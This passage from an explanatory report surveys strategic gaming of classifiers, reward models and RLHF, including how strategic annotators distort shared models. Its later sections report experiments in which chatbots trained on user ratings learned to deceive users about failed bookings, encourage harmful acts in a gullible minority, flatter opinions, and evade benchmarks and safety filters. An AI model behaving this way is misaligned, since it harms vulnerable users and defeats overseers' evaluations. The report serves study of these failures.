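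### Real scores show few crowds and gaps

If many people gamed perfectly, researchers would see crowds and gaps at well-known cut-offs. Jagadeesan and colleagues collect three cases in which data exists.

- **Credit scores.** In American data from 2003, scores ran from 300 to 850 and lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates. The distribution of scores looks continuous, with people at every level. Lenders also looked at other information and used different cut-offs, which would blur any crowd at 620.
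- **Yelp ratings.** Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, and an extra half star can bring in many customers. A restaurant just below a rounding point therefore has a reason to post fake reviews. A 2012 study found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at these points.
- **School exams in New York.** Scores did jump at the pass mark, because teachers who were grading the papers pushed students just over it. Reforms in 2012 largely ended this, and the jumps disappeared.

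The exam case supports the perfect-response model in one respect, since it shows that people who know the rule and control the score can hit a cut-off precisely. The students had as much reason to pass as before, but they couldn't fine-tune their scores the way the teachers had.

These cases are good evidence against large numbers of perfect gamers but weaker evidence for noisy ones, since the data would look just as smooth if hardly anybody gamed. The field experiment in Kenya is more useful here because its participants were responding to a rule they could see, and they both overshot and undershot.

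### Experiments with mixtures in 2026

More recent work tries either to predict imperfect responses or to avoid having to predict them. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, using three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In their model, people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a rough personal reference point, and distort probabilities. At one setting of their formula, an 80% chance of acceptance feels like 60%, and a 5% chance feels like about 13%.

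A classifier built for perfectly rational gamers can fail in two ways. Lv and colleagues use the term *over-defence* for a threshold that is too high because the designers expected gaming that never happens, so the classifier rejects qualified people who don't change their features. *Under-defence* occurs when people change their features more than the designers expected, so the threshold is too low and the classifier accepts some people it should reject.

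Both kinds of classifier were tested on six data sets with simulated applicants. In the mixed population, 20% of applicants were fully rational and the rest were biased. On the credit data, the standard classifier was right 76.1% of the time when everyone was rational, but only 72.1% on the mixture. The classifier that allowed for biases reached 79.1% on the mixture. Its advantage on mixtures ranged from about 4 to 9 percentage points across the data sets. When everyone was rational, its results ranged from 1 point better than the standard classifier's to 3 points worse. In a separate test, removing any one of the three biases from the model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points, so no single bias explains the improvement.

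The simulated applicants had much the same biases that the new classifier was designed for, which gives it an advantage it might not have with real people. The 80% also count as strategic in this report's sense, because they still try to game the classifier, though some give up and end up looking the same as people who never tried. And the experiment trains a classifier against predicted behaviour, so it can't show whether repeated retraining would reach a stable result.

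Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, avoid predicting behaviour. They split the performative risk of a new model into two parts:

PR(new) = Risk(new, D(current)) + [Risk(new, D(new)) − Risk(new, D(current))].

The first part is the new model's error on the data developers already have. The bracket is the extra error that appears when people respond to the new model. Ordinary retraining minimizes only the first part. In the example above, moving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduces the first part by 184 errors, but the bracket adds more than 21,000.

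Their method estimates the bracket by deploying slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter, and recording how the population responds. It then takes a step that should reduce the total, but only within a "trust region" around the current model. If the actual improvement roughly matches the predicted one, the method accepts the step and may enlarge the region. Otherwise it returns to the previous model and shrinks the region.

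Du and colleagues tested this on credit and income data with simulated responses. When everyone followed the same linear rule, methods that assumed such a rule did better for the same amount of data. When two groups shifted their features in opposite directions, the trust-region method did best, and one of the methods that assumed a linear rule ended further from a solution than it started. In another test, they varied the second group's share of the population from 0 to 100%. The trust-region method got about equally close to a solution at every share, while two of its rivals worked well near 0 and 100% but often failed in between. How strongly people's responses differed mattered more than how many kinds of response there were.

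Both groups in these tests respond to the model, so neither is non-strategic in the sense of Proposition 2. The method also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model, and a simple count of wrong acceptances and rejections doesn't change smoothly. Every trial deployment affects real people, even if the developers later reject the step. A model with 100 parameters needs about 100 trial deployments per step, so the method is infeasible for a chatbot with billions of parameters.

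### From classifiers to reward models

In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers repeat a chatbot's training loop several times. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that this is a case of performative prediction, because the reward model shapes the chatbot, whose answers then become the data for the next reward model.

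They also describe the loop as a version of strategic classification in which the chatbot does the gaming, because training pushes its answers towards whatever scores well. The assumption of perfect response, which describes loan applicants poorly, fits a chatbot in training better because each update uses the reward model's exact scores.

By a standard theorem, retraining converges quickly to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and the data is not too sensitive to the model. The sensitivity condition means that a small change in the model's parameters produces only a proportionally small change in the data. The video platform described earlier meets this condition because its feedback coefficient is 0.5, so each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable point. If the coefficient were above 1, the distance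 would grow every round.

Wolf and colleagues argue that iterated RLHF generally violates the sensitivity condition. Developers optimize the chatbot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and a small change in the reward model can greatly change which chatbot is best. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and that their scores differ by 0.01. In theory, the best chatbot under a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight w multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.01/w). At w = 0.0001, the weight that Wolf and colleagues use, the factor is e^100, so the chatbot practically always gives that answer. If a small refit reversed the two scores, it would practically always give the other one. At w = 0.1, the factor is only about 1.1, and the same reversal would hardly matter. A stronger penalty therefore makes the chatbot respond more gradually to changes in the reward model, much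 as noise makes applicants respond more gradually, but it also limits optimization. Real training stops well short of the theoretical best, which also makes the response less abrupt.

The guarantee also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have. Retraining may still converge without the guarantee, but developers have to run it to find out.

Wolf and colleagues trained a small chatbot, with 410 million parameters, over four rounds. In each round, a larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, heavy optimization made the chatbot's gold score collapse below zero. By the fourth, the reward model fitted to these labels was much closer to the gold model, and the score no longer collapsed. Most methods improved little after the third round, however, and some over-optimization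 remained.

Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds of training worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round was the safest choice. When the researchers continued from the latest chatbot, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered.

One fixed model provides every label in this loop, so it contains no mixture of users. Proposition 2 also does not apply directly to human feedback. In the proposition, people change their features, but the decision-maker still learns who was truly qualified. Reward learning has no such record, because strategic users change the labels themselves and non-strategic users react to answers that the model wrote. Feedback also has no sharp cut-off for users to crowd around, and few users know enough about a reward model to target it. Human feedback therefore seems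 unlikely to reproduce the cycle exactly. The neglected bracket still applies, however, since a reward model that fits today's comparisons may fit badly once users respond to the chatbot trained with it.

Non-strategic users could have the opposite effect in reward learning and help the loop settle. There seems to be no experiment on this, but a simple calculation shows how it might work. Suppose everyone wants answers of 100 words, the chatbot writes 140, and the developers take ratings at face value. Non-strategic raters give ratings that point to 100. Strategic raters exaggerate to push the chatbot down, so their ratings point to 40, which is 1.5 times as far below the target as the chatbot is above it. If all raters are strategic, the next chatbot writes 40 words. The raters then push the other way and get 190, and the swings keep growing. If half the raters are non-strategic, the lengths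 go from 140 to 70, then to about 122 and 83, and close in on 100.

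## What gaming costs the users who do not game

Gaming can hurt people who never game the system, because developers usually respond with a stricter rule for everyone. In the retraining example, a threshold of 1.5 would keep out most unqualified gamers, but it would also turn away nearly all the qualified people who don't game.

Feedback on a chatbot involves no threshold, but many people share one model, so one person's exaggerated feedback can change the answers everyone else gets.

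### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what a strict rule costs the people it ought to accept. They define the burden on one person as the cost of the cheapest change that would get that person accepted. The *social burden* of a classifier f is the average over qualified people:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ], where the minimum is over all x′ with f(x′) = 1.

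Here c(x, x′) is the cost of changing features x to x′, and y = 1 means that the person is qualified. Anyone the classifier already accepts has a burden of zero. Everyone else's burden is the full cost of reaching the threshold, even if they would never think the change worthwhile.

For the retraining example, where acceptance is worth 1, the figures are:

| Threshold | Social burden | Share of qualified gamers rejected | Share of qualified non-gamers rejected |
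|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 7% | 93% |

At a threshold of 1.5, the average qualified person would have to spend half the value of acceptance to get in.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds under fairly weak conditions: looking more qualified takes effort or money, looking much more qualified takes more, and looking less qualified takes none. Under these conditions, any threshold that is more accurate than the one that would be best without gaming also has a higher social burden. They argue that institutions should often settle for a threshold between that one and the most accurate one. Their examples include disaster relief, where the people who most need help may find it very hard to change how they appear on paper, but gamers can use up aid that others need.

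A decision-maker can also raise the threshold gradually, as people learn to game it. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

### The cost of expecting too much gaming

How strict a rule becomes depends on how much gaming its designers expect. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a single score and under mild assumptions, designers who expect everyone to game perfectly will choose the highest threshold of any in a broad class of models of behaviour, and so impose the highest social burden. The class includes any population in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth, and nobody accepted at one threshold would be rejected at a lower one. People who never game meet both conditions, and so do many who game badly.

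In the example, nobody who starts below 0.5 can reach 1.5 by gaming. Raising the threshold above 1.5 would therefore newly exclude only people who are more likely to be qualified than not, so no such threshold can be best for any population in the class. A lower threshold is often best. If half the population never games, the best threshold is 1, which produces about 25,100 errors. A developer who assumed that everyone games would choose 1.5 and make about 26,700 errors. That threshold would also nearly quadruple the social burden and reject 93% of qualified non-gamers instead of half.

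### When gaming costs some people more than others

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups that both game the system but face different costs. Its running example is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Wealthier applicants can buy coaching that raises their scores without preparing them any better for university.

Suppose that applicants in both groups are qualified if they would score at least 50 without coaching. Applicants in group A can add up to 20 points before coaching costs more than admission is worth, while those in group B can add only 10. The cut-off that would admit all the qualified applicants and no others is therefore 70 for group A and 60 for group B. The university has to use one cut-off for both, often because the law forbids separate ones. If it chooses 65, it admits unqualified applicants from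 group A whose uncoached scores are between 45 and 50, and rejects qualified applicants from group B whose uncoached scores are between 50 and 55.

Hu and colleagues prove that the errors always follow this pattern. Any cut-off outside the range from 60 to 70 leads to avoidable mistakes, and within that range every wrong acceptance is in group A and every wrong rejection is in group B. This is true even if the university knows both groups' costs exactly. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions based on several features when costs are linear.

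If the two groups are the same size and their scores are evenly spread, the total number of errors in the exam example is the same at every cut-off from 60 to 70, so the university's choice only determines which group the errors affect. Hu and colleagues show that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the shape of the costs can determine which cut-off is best. If each extra point costs more than the last, the best cut-off sorts group A perfectly, and group B suffers all the errors. If each extra point costs less, the best cut-off sorts group B perfectly.

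Groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A higher threshold therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups, even if raising a score is equally hard for both. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard they are to raise, and the data doesn't show who gamed.

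### A subsidy that leaves both groups worse off

Hu and colleagues prove that trying to help the disadvantaged group by paying part of its costs can make some people in both groups worse off and nobody in either group better off. In their example, scores run from 0 to 1, the groups are the same size, and the right standard is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B. The standards differ because past disadvantage can lower a group's scores without making its members less able.

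Without a subsidy, the decision-maker sets the threshold at about 0.398. That threshold sorts group B perfectly but also accepts unqualified members of group A, those with original scores between 0.272 and 0.4. If the decision-maker can pay part of group B's costs, its best plan is to pay about 44% of them and raise the threshold to 0.546. This eliminates group A's undeserved acceptances but rejects qualified members of group B with scores between 0.3 and 0.348.

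Those who still get in also pay more. Under the example's cost formulas, a member of group B with a score of 0.35 would pay about 0.47 to reach the old threshold and about 0.99 to reach the new one after the subsidy. The decision-maker's error rate falls from about 6.4% to 2.4%.

The subsidy does harm because the decision-maker uses it to justify a stricter rule. Under the old threshold, it would have lowered group B's costs and harmed nobody in either group. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions offering such help keep their old classification rule. They give other examples of subsidies that backfire, including one in which the decision-maker counts a wrong rejection as twice as bad as a wrong acceptance, but they don't claim that subsidies usually do.

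### People who never game

Everyone in Hu and colleagues' model responds optimally to the rule, so their results don't directly cover non-strategic users. A natural way to include them is to raise group B's cost of gaming until it is never worthwhile. In the exam example, coaching then adds nothing to group B's scores, so the cut-off that sorts this group perfectly falls from 60 to 50, and the range of reasonable cut-offs grows to 50–70. If scores are evenly spread and gamers outnumber non-gamers, the university makes the fewest errors with a cut-off of 70. It then classifies every gamer correctly but rejects every qualified non-gamer who scores below 70.

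A person who could easily game the system but never thinks of it gets the same result as someone who can't. Lack of information can also count as a cost of gaming. Milli and colleagues mention high-achieving students from poor families who don't apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them. But subsidizing coaching doesn't help people who don't know that coaching matters.

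Social burden is also a poor measure in this extreme case, because one qualified person with an infinite cost makes the average infinite. The share of qualified non-gamers the rule rejects is more informative.

Gaming can also harm other people even if the threshold does not change. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to each person's payoff for the harm that other people's gaming does to them. For instance, if every parent buys books to impress a school, books become more expensive. In the paper's loan example, a bank makes its approval process stricter as more applicants manipulate their reports. The harm one applicant does to another is the square of the sum of their two changes, so an applicant who changes nothing still suffers the square of the other's change. The paper assumes this formula rather than measuring how banks react.

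### One annotator can move a shared model

Ten people share an assistant that writes summaries. Nine of them want 4 sentences and one wants 10. If the developer asks everyone what length they want and uses the mean, honest answers give 4.6. But if the tenth person asks for 64, the mean rises to 10. That person gets the length they wanted, and the other nine get summaries that are 6 sentences too long instead of 0.6. If the developer uses the median, the result is 4 whether or not the tenth person exaggerates.

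The trick depends on an open-ended scale. If 10 were the highest possible answer, the tenth person couldn't exaggerate. Annotators who only choose between two answers can still exaggerate over many comparisons by being too consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who prefers A in 73 comparisons out of 100 gives it a fitted lead of about 1 point. If they choose A 99 times instead, the fitted lead is ln(99), or about 4.6.

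*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward function to each annotator and then combine them. One such method chooses the model with the highest total reward. In the paper's simplest example, which I have put in terms of brevity and sources, one annotator values only brevity and the other only sources. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on sources. If both annotators give honest feedback, A totals 1 and B totals ¾, so the method chooses A.

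The first annotator can do better by pretending to dislike sources as much as they like brevity. Answer A then appears worth nothing to them, so its total falls to ½ and B wins. The first annotator's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the honest annotator's falls from ½ to 0. The same lie works against a method that tries to help the worst-off annotator, because the liar seems worst off under A.

The damage to others can also be far larger than the liar's gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which every annotator but one wants the same answer. The other answer has a little of something the remaining annotator likes and a lot of a feature nobody cares about. That annotator gets the second answer chosen by pretending to strongly prefer the feature. They gain very little, but the others lose nearly everything. This is a worst case that assumes each annotator's reported preferences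 are estimated exactly, and it doesn't show how much harm one annotator would do to a commercial chatbot.

Ordinary reward models pool everyone's comparisons, which limits the weight of any one annotator but does not remove the incentive to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) explains that training on pooled comparisons can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A beats B by 8 to 7. If the two switch to B, C, A, then A drops to 6 and B wins. The three honest annotators lose their first choice because the other two falsely ranked C above A.

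### What it costs to remove the incentive

A training method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats each answer as a candidate in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must always follow one fixed voter. A training method that always follows one annotator will sometimes choose an answer that only this annotator wants, even when another answer would have pleased all ten annotators almost as much. A strategyproof method can instead consider only two fixed answers, but both may be bad. Choosing between these methods at random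 doesn't remove the problem.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method then has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each annotator, since the comparisons are noisy.
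3. Take the median across annotators, one feature at a time.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

If the method had each annotator's exact reported weights, lying would never help, because exaggerating a weight that is already above the median has no effect. With noisy estimates, a small incentive to lie remains. The bound on this incentive shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover the full range of models that training could produce, because a lie could push training towards any of them.

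The assumption that features are independent is strong. It fails in the example about brevity and sources, where the developer must choose between two fixed packages. Features of real answers are often linked this way. For example, adding sources makes an answer longer.

The median also has a drawback when everyone is honest. If each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from their preferred length, the ten people sharing the assistant have a total dissatisfaction of 32.4 at the honest mean, 36 at the median and 324 at the manipulated mean. The median protects the group from manipulation while adding little dissatisfaction, but it gives the person who wants 10 sentences no influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best model as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but this requires the median and the mean to converge. They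 do if preferences are spread symmetrically. If nine people in ten want 4 sentences and the tenth wants 10, the gap stays at 0.6 however many people join.

An and Du still list robustness to strategic manipulation among the open problems in 2026.

### How sincere families lost their places in Boston

School choice shows who loses when only some people are strategic. Until 2005, Boston's public schools assigned places in rounds. In the first round, each school considered only the children who had ranked it first, and filled its places in order of priority, which depended on things like living nearby. Second choices counted only if places remained. A family that ranked a popular school first and failed to get in could find its second choice already full, even if its child had a high priority there.

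Some parents understood this and avoided ranking two popular schools at the top, but others did not. Nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their first two choices, and 27% of those students got none of the schools on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many unassigned students could have got one of their stated choices with a different strategy.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, model "sincere" students, who report their true preferences, and "sophisticated" students, who choose the ranking that works best given what others do. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes are the same as if each sincere student had lost priority to sophisticated students at every school except the one that the sincere student ranks first.

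They illustrate the result with three families and three schools, each with one place. The sincere family prefers school A, then B, then C, and has the highest priority at B. One sophisticated family, which has a higher priority at A than the sincere family, ranks A first, and the other ranks B first. A and B fill up in the first round, and the sincere family gets C, its last choice.

Boston switched to a system in which places stay provisional until the process ends. After A rejects the sincere family, it can now apply to B and displace the family with the lower priority. Ranking schools honestly is always a best strategy, so families no longer need to know any tricks. Pathak and Sönmez prove that each sophisticated family did at least as well in the best equilibrium of the old system as in the new one, which may explain why the leader of a well-informed parents' group opposed the change.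 Pathak and Sönmez also prove that a sincere family does at least as well after it becomes sophisticated. But no other sophisticated family gains from this and some may lose, so sophisticated families have little reason to teach sincere ones.

Not every sincere student loses under the old system, however. Even in the original model, some gain at the expense of other sincere students. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, study large random markets in which schools sort students into broad priority classes. They find that many sincere and many sophisticated students prefer the old system, while many of each prefer the new one. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere, if others know they are.

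School places are also limited, so a child who takes the last one keeps another child out, whereas a music service can recommend the same song to any number of people. The comparison better fits a chatbot that has to settle on one style for everyone.

### When strategic users help the others

Collective strategic behaviour can also benefit people who do not take part. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a campaign to boost niche content improves some users' recommendations and makes nobody's worse. The conditions concern how much of the ratings table the recommender keeps when compressing it into patterns.

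In a small example that fits their model, eight mainstream readers value a popular book at 1 and a niche book at 0, and three niche readers have the opposite tastes. The strength of each taste pattern is its singular value, which here is the square root of the number of readers who share it, about 2.83 for the mainstream pattern and 1.73 for the niche one. If the recommender keeps only patterns stronger than 1.8, it loses the niche pattern and recommends the popular book to everyone.

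Now four of the mainstream readers also rate the niche book. A rating of 0.3 raises the weaker pattern only to about 1.75, which changes nothing. A rating of 0.8 raises it to about 1.83, so the recommender keeps both patterns and every reader gets their favourite book. With a rating of 1.2, the niche readers still get their book, but the recommender wrongly infers that the four helpers prefer it too.

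The main proofs assume that the two groups like entirely different items and that the minority's patterns are all weaker than the majority's. Fedorova and colleagues extend the results to some groups with overlapping tastes. They also give an algorithm that calculates a suitable rating, or returns zero if it can't guarantee an improvement. The algorithm requires participants to coordinate and share information, which may be difficult in a spontaneous online campaign.

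The platform benefits too if it cares about accurate recommendations or total engagement, so it has less reason to suppress this kind of strategic behaviour than a lender has to resist gaming.

"Nobody worse off" refers only to the recommendations people receive, because the measure of welfare leaves out the time that helpers spend on books they don't want. The Goodreads simulation only partly supports the claim, since stable average accuracy can hide losses for some readers. The proof also depends on what the participants are trying to do. As Fedorova and colleagues point out, bots and coordinated negative reviews can change other people's recommendations through the same shared table.

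## How training on feedback finds the users it can influence

Training on feedback can harm users even when nobody games the system. If a chatbot or recommender can change how a person rates its outputs, training for higher ratings rewards it for doing so, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether the output got better or the person became easier to please.

### When the person giving the ratings can change

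Carroll and colleagues model this problem with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. The world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the system collects a reward R(s, a, s′). The reward function R never changes.

In a DR-MDP, the person also has a *cognitive state* m, which covers everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_m. The system's actions can change the person as well as the world, so the model specifies

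P(s′, m′ | s, m, a),

the probability of each new state of the world and the person, given the current ones and the action.

The same person can therefore give the same event different scores at different times. Bob, from the earlier conspiracy example, scores the material at −100 while he is unconvinced and at +100 once it has convinced him. Leaving him alone returns him to the unconvinced state. Suppose he scores being left alone at 0 in both states.

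Showing Bob the material at all three steps is worth −300 by unconvinced Bob's standards and +300 by convinced Bob's. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. Even exact predictions of how Bob would change wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the system would still need a rule for which of his ratings to count.

Converting Bob raises total ratings only over a long enough period, and Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for permanent changes of mind. If a person's average rating can be higher in the long run after the change than without it, a system that maximizes ratings over a long enough period will cause the change. Even a tiny difference is enough. For example, a conversion that loses 100 points once and then adds 1 point per step breaks even after 100 steps.

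Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but disillusions the user later, so it benefits a system that plans one step ahead but not one that plans further. YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight rules for which ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might give such a system. The table applies them to Bob over three steps, starting from the unconvinced state.

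| Objective | Whose standards count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him | Rewards any change of mind that raises later ratings |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step | Ignores what he thought before |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever views he started with |
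| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his views develop | Leaves him alone | Can rule out nearly every action |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Bob, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
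| ParetoUD | Every version's, and none may do worse than without the system | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Some of the rules that protect Bob fail for other people. In another of the paper's examples, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that scores by his original preferences encourages him to become one and keeps him at it, even though he then scores every step at −10. Scoring by a person's original preferences therefore doesn't guarantee that the system won't change them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influencing people in ways they may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

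They compare the usual way of training chatbots to final reward, because annotators score an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out information can all raise the score this way.

All these examples assume that the system already knows how people's evaluations change, whereas real training has to discover this by trial and error.

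### Chatbots trained on simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot trained on user ratings would learn harmful ways to raise them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. They collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and retrained the chatbot on them, repeating the cycle until ratings stopped rising. The retraining method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. It needs only ratings of single replies, not comparisons between pairs of replies.

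They built four environments, with 128,000 different opening situations in total:

- In *therapy-talk*, users say that they badly want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and like replies that support them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even to give advice on how to do it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
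- In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who try it enjoy it at first and then rate the chatbot higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In *political-questions*, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion a question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

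In these first tests, all users gave feedback that rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would prefer a difficult truth, so they split its users into two groups. "Gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. "Non-gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting independence, and they rewarded good advice.

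When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others properly. Two users with almost identical messages but different character traits got opposite advice. The result also held when users' backgrounds didn't reveal that the gameable ones were gullible, so the chatbot could learn from other differences between the groups. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the gameable share got smaller.

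### Why targeting raises the average rating

Training on feedback can favor targeting gameable users even when they are a small minority. Suppose these users rate harmful encouragement 1 and good advice 0, while everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement gets 0.02. Encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else good advice gets 1.00. The chatbot can do this only if it can tell the groups apart. Otherwise, the best it can do is give everyone good advice.

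The chatbot can raise its average rating without identifying gameable users perfectly. Suppose that 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others mention that they rely on the chatbot for all their decisions. About 65% of the people who say this are gameable, and giving harmful encouragement to everyone who says it raises the average rating to 0.988. For every 18 gameable users who get this encouragement, about 10 other people do. But if 5% of the others say it, only 27% of the people who say it are gameable, and encouraging them all lowers the average to 0.949.

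So it matters how well a chatbot can tell which users are gameable, as well as how many there are. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will rate it, so training can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with memory can combine what they say over months.

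### Why benchmarks and safety measures fell short

The targeted behaviour hardly showed up in standard tests. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Averaging explains part of this. If 20 prompts in a benchmark of 1,000 resembled messages from gameable users, and the chatbot went from never responding harmfully to those prompts to always doing so, the average rate of harmful responses would rise by only 2 percentage points. If no prompts resembled those messages, it wouldn't rise at all.

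But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because benchmark scores often stayed the same even when training had made the chatbot harmful to every user in its environment. The benchmarks seem to have measured different kinds of sycophancy and harm from those the chatbot had learned. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like the ones used in training, but usually only the developer can do that.

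The chatbot's written reasoning was also a poor guide. The researchers had one chatbot, trained with 10% gameable users, write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often openly endorsed manipulating users for their own benefit.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the chatbot was safer than it was. We would expect this result if the chatbot can distinguish the safety examples from conversations with gameable users, because it can then behave well in the safety examples and still get high ratings from those users.

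The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

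The filter backfired in booking-assistance. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. The judge was worse at recognizing this subtler behaviour. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognized and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that were left.

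### Gameable users are not the same as non-strategic users

The 2% result doesn't directly support the conjecture that influence falls hardest on non-strategic users, because the experiment doesn't compare strategic users with non-strategic ones. Neither group's description mentions what effect users expect their ratings to have later, so both groups are best understood as non-strategic. Training harmed only one of them, which means that being non-strategic was not enough to make a simulated user a target.

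A malicious strategic user who rewards harmful replies, hoping to get more of them, gives the same ratings as a gullible user who sincerely likes them. Training that responds only to ratings and cues would target both. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could train a chatbot, on purpose or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile.

How much influence the 2% result involves is also debatable, because therapy-talk users already want to do the harmful thing and the chatbot learns to go along with them. Action-advice is a better example, since the chatbot there changes what undecided people do, but Williams and colleagues call its feedback unrealistic and didn't test a 2% minority in it. In booking-assistance, no user can see that the booking failed, so a strategic user would be fooled as easily as anyone else.

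The experiments support the narrower claim that training can find a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, if something in the conversation identifies them. The conjecture would follow if non-strategic people were more likely to belong to such groups, but experiments with simulated users can't show whether they are.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a simpler case because users often reveal what the chatbot should say to agree with them, for example by writing "I think the answer is X." In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a reward model makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a false claim.

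They compare the starting model with the best possible model under the usual penalty for drifting away from it. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. Let r be the answer's reward and w the weight of the penalty. For any one prompt,

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, e^(r/w)) / E[e^(r/w)],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens when e^(r/w) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

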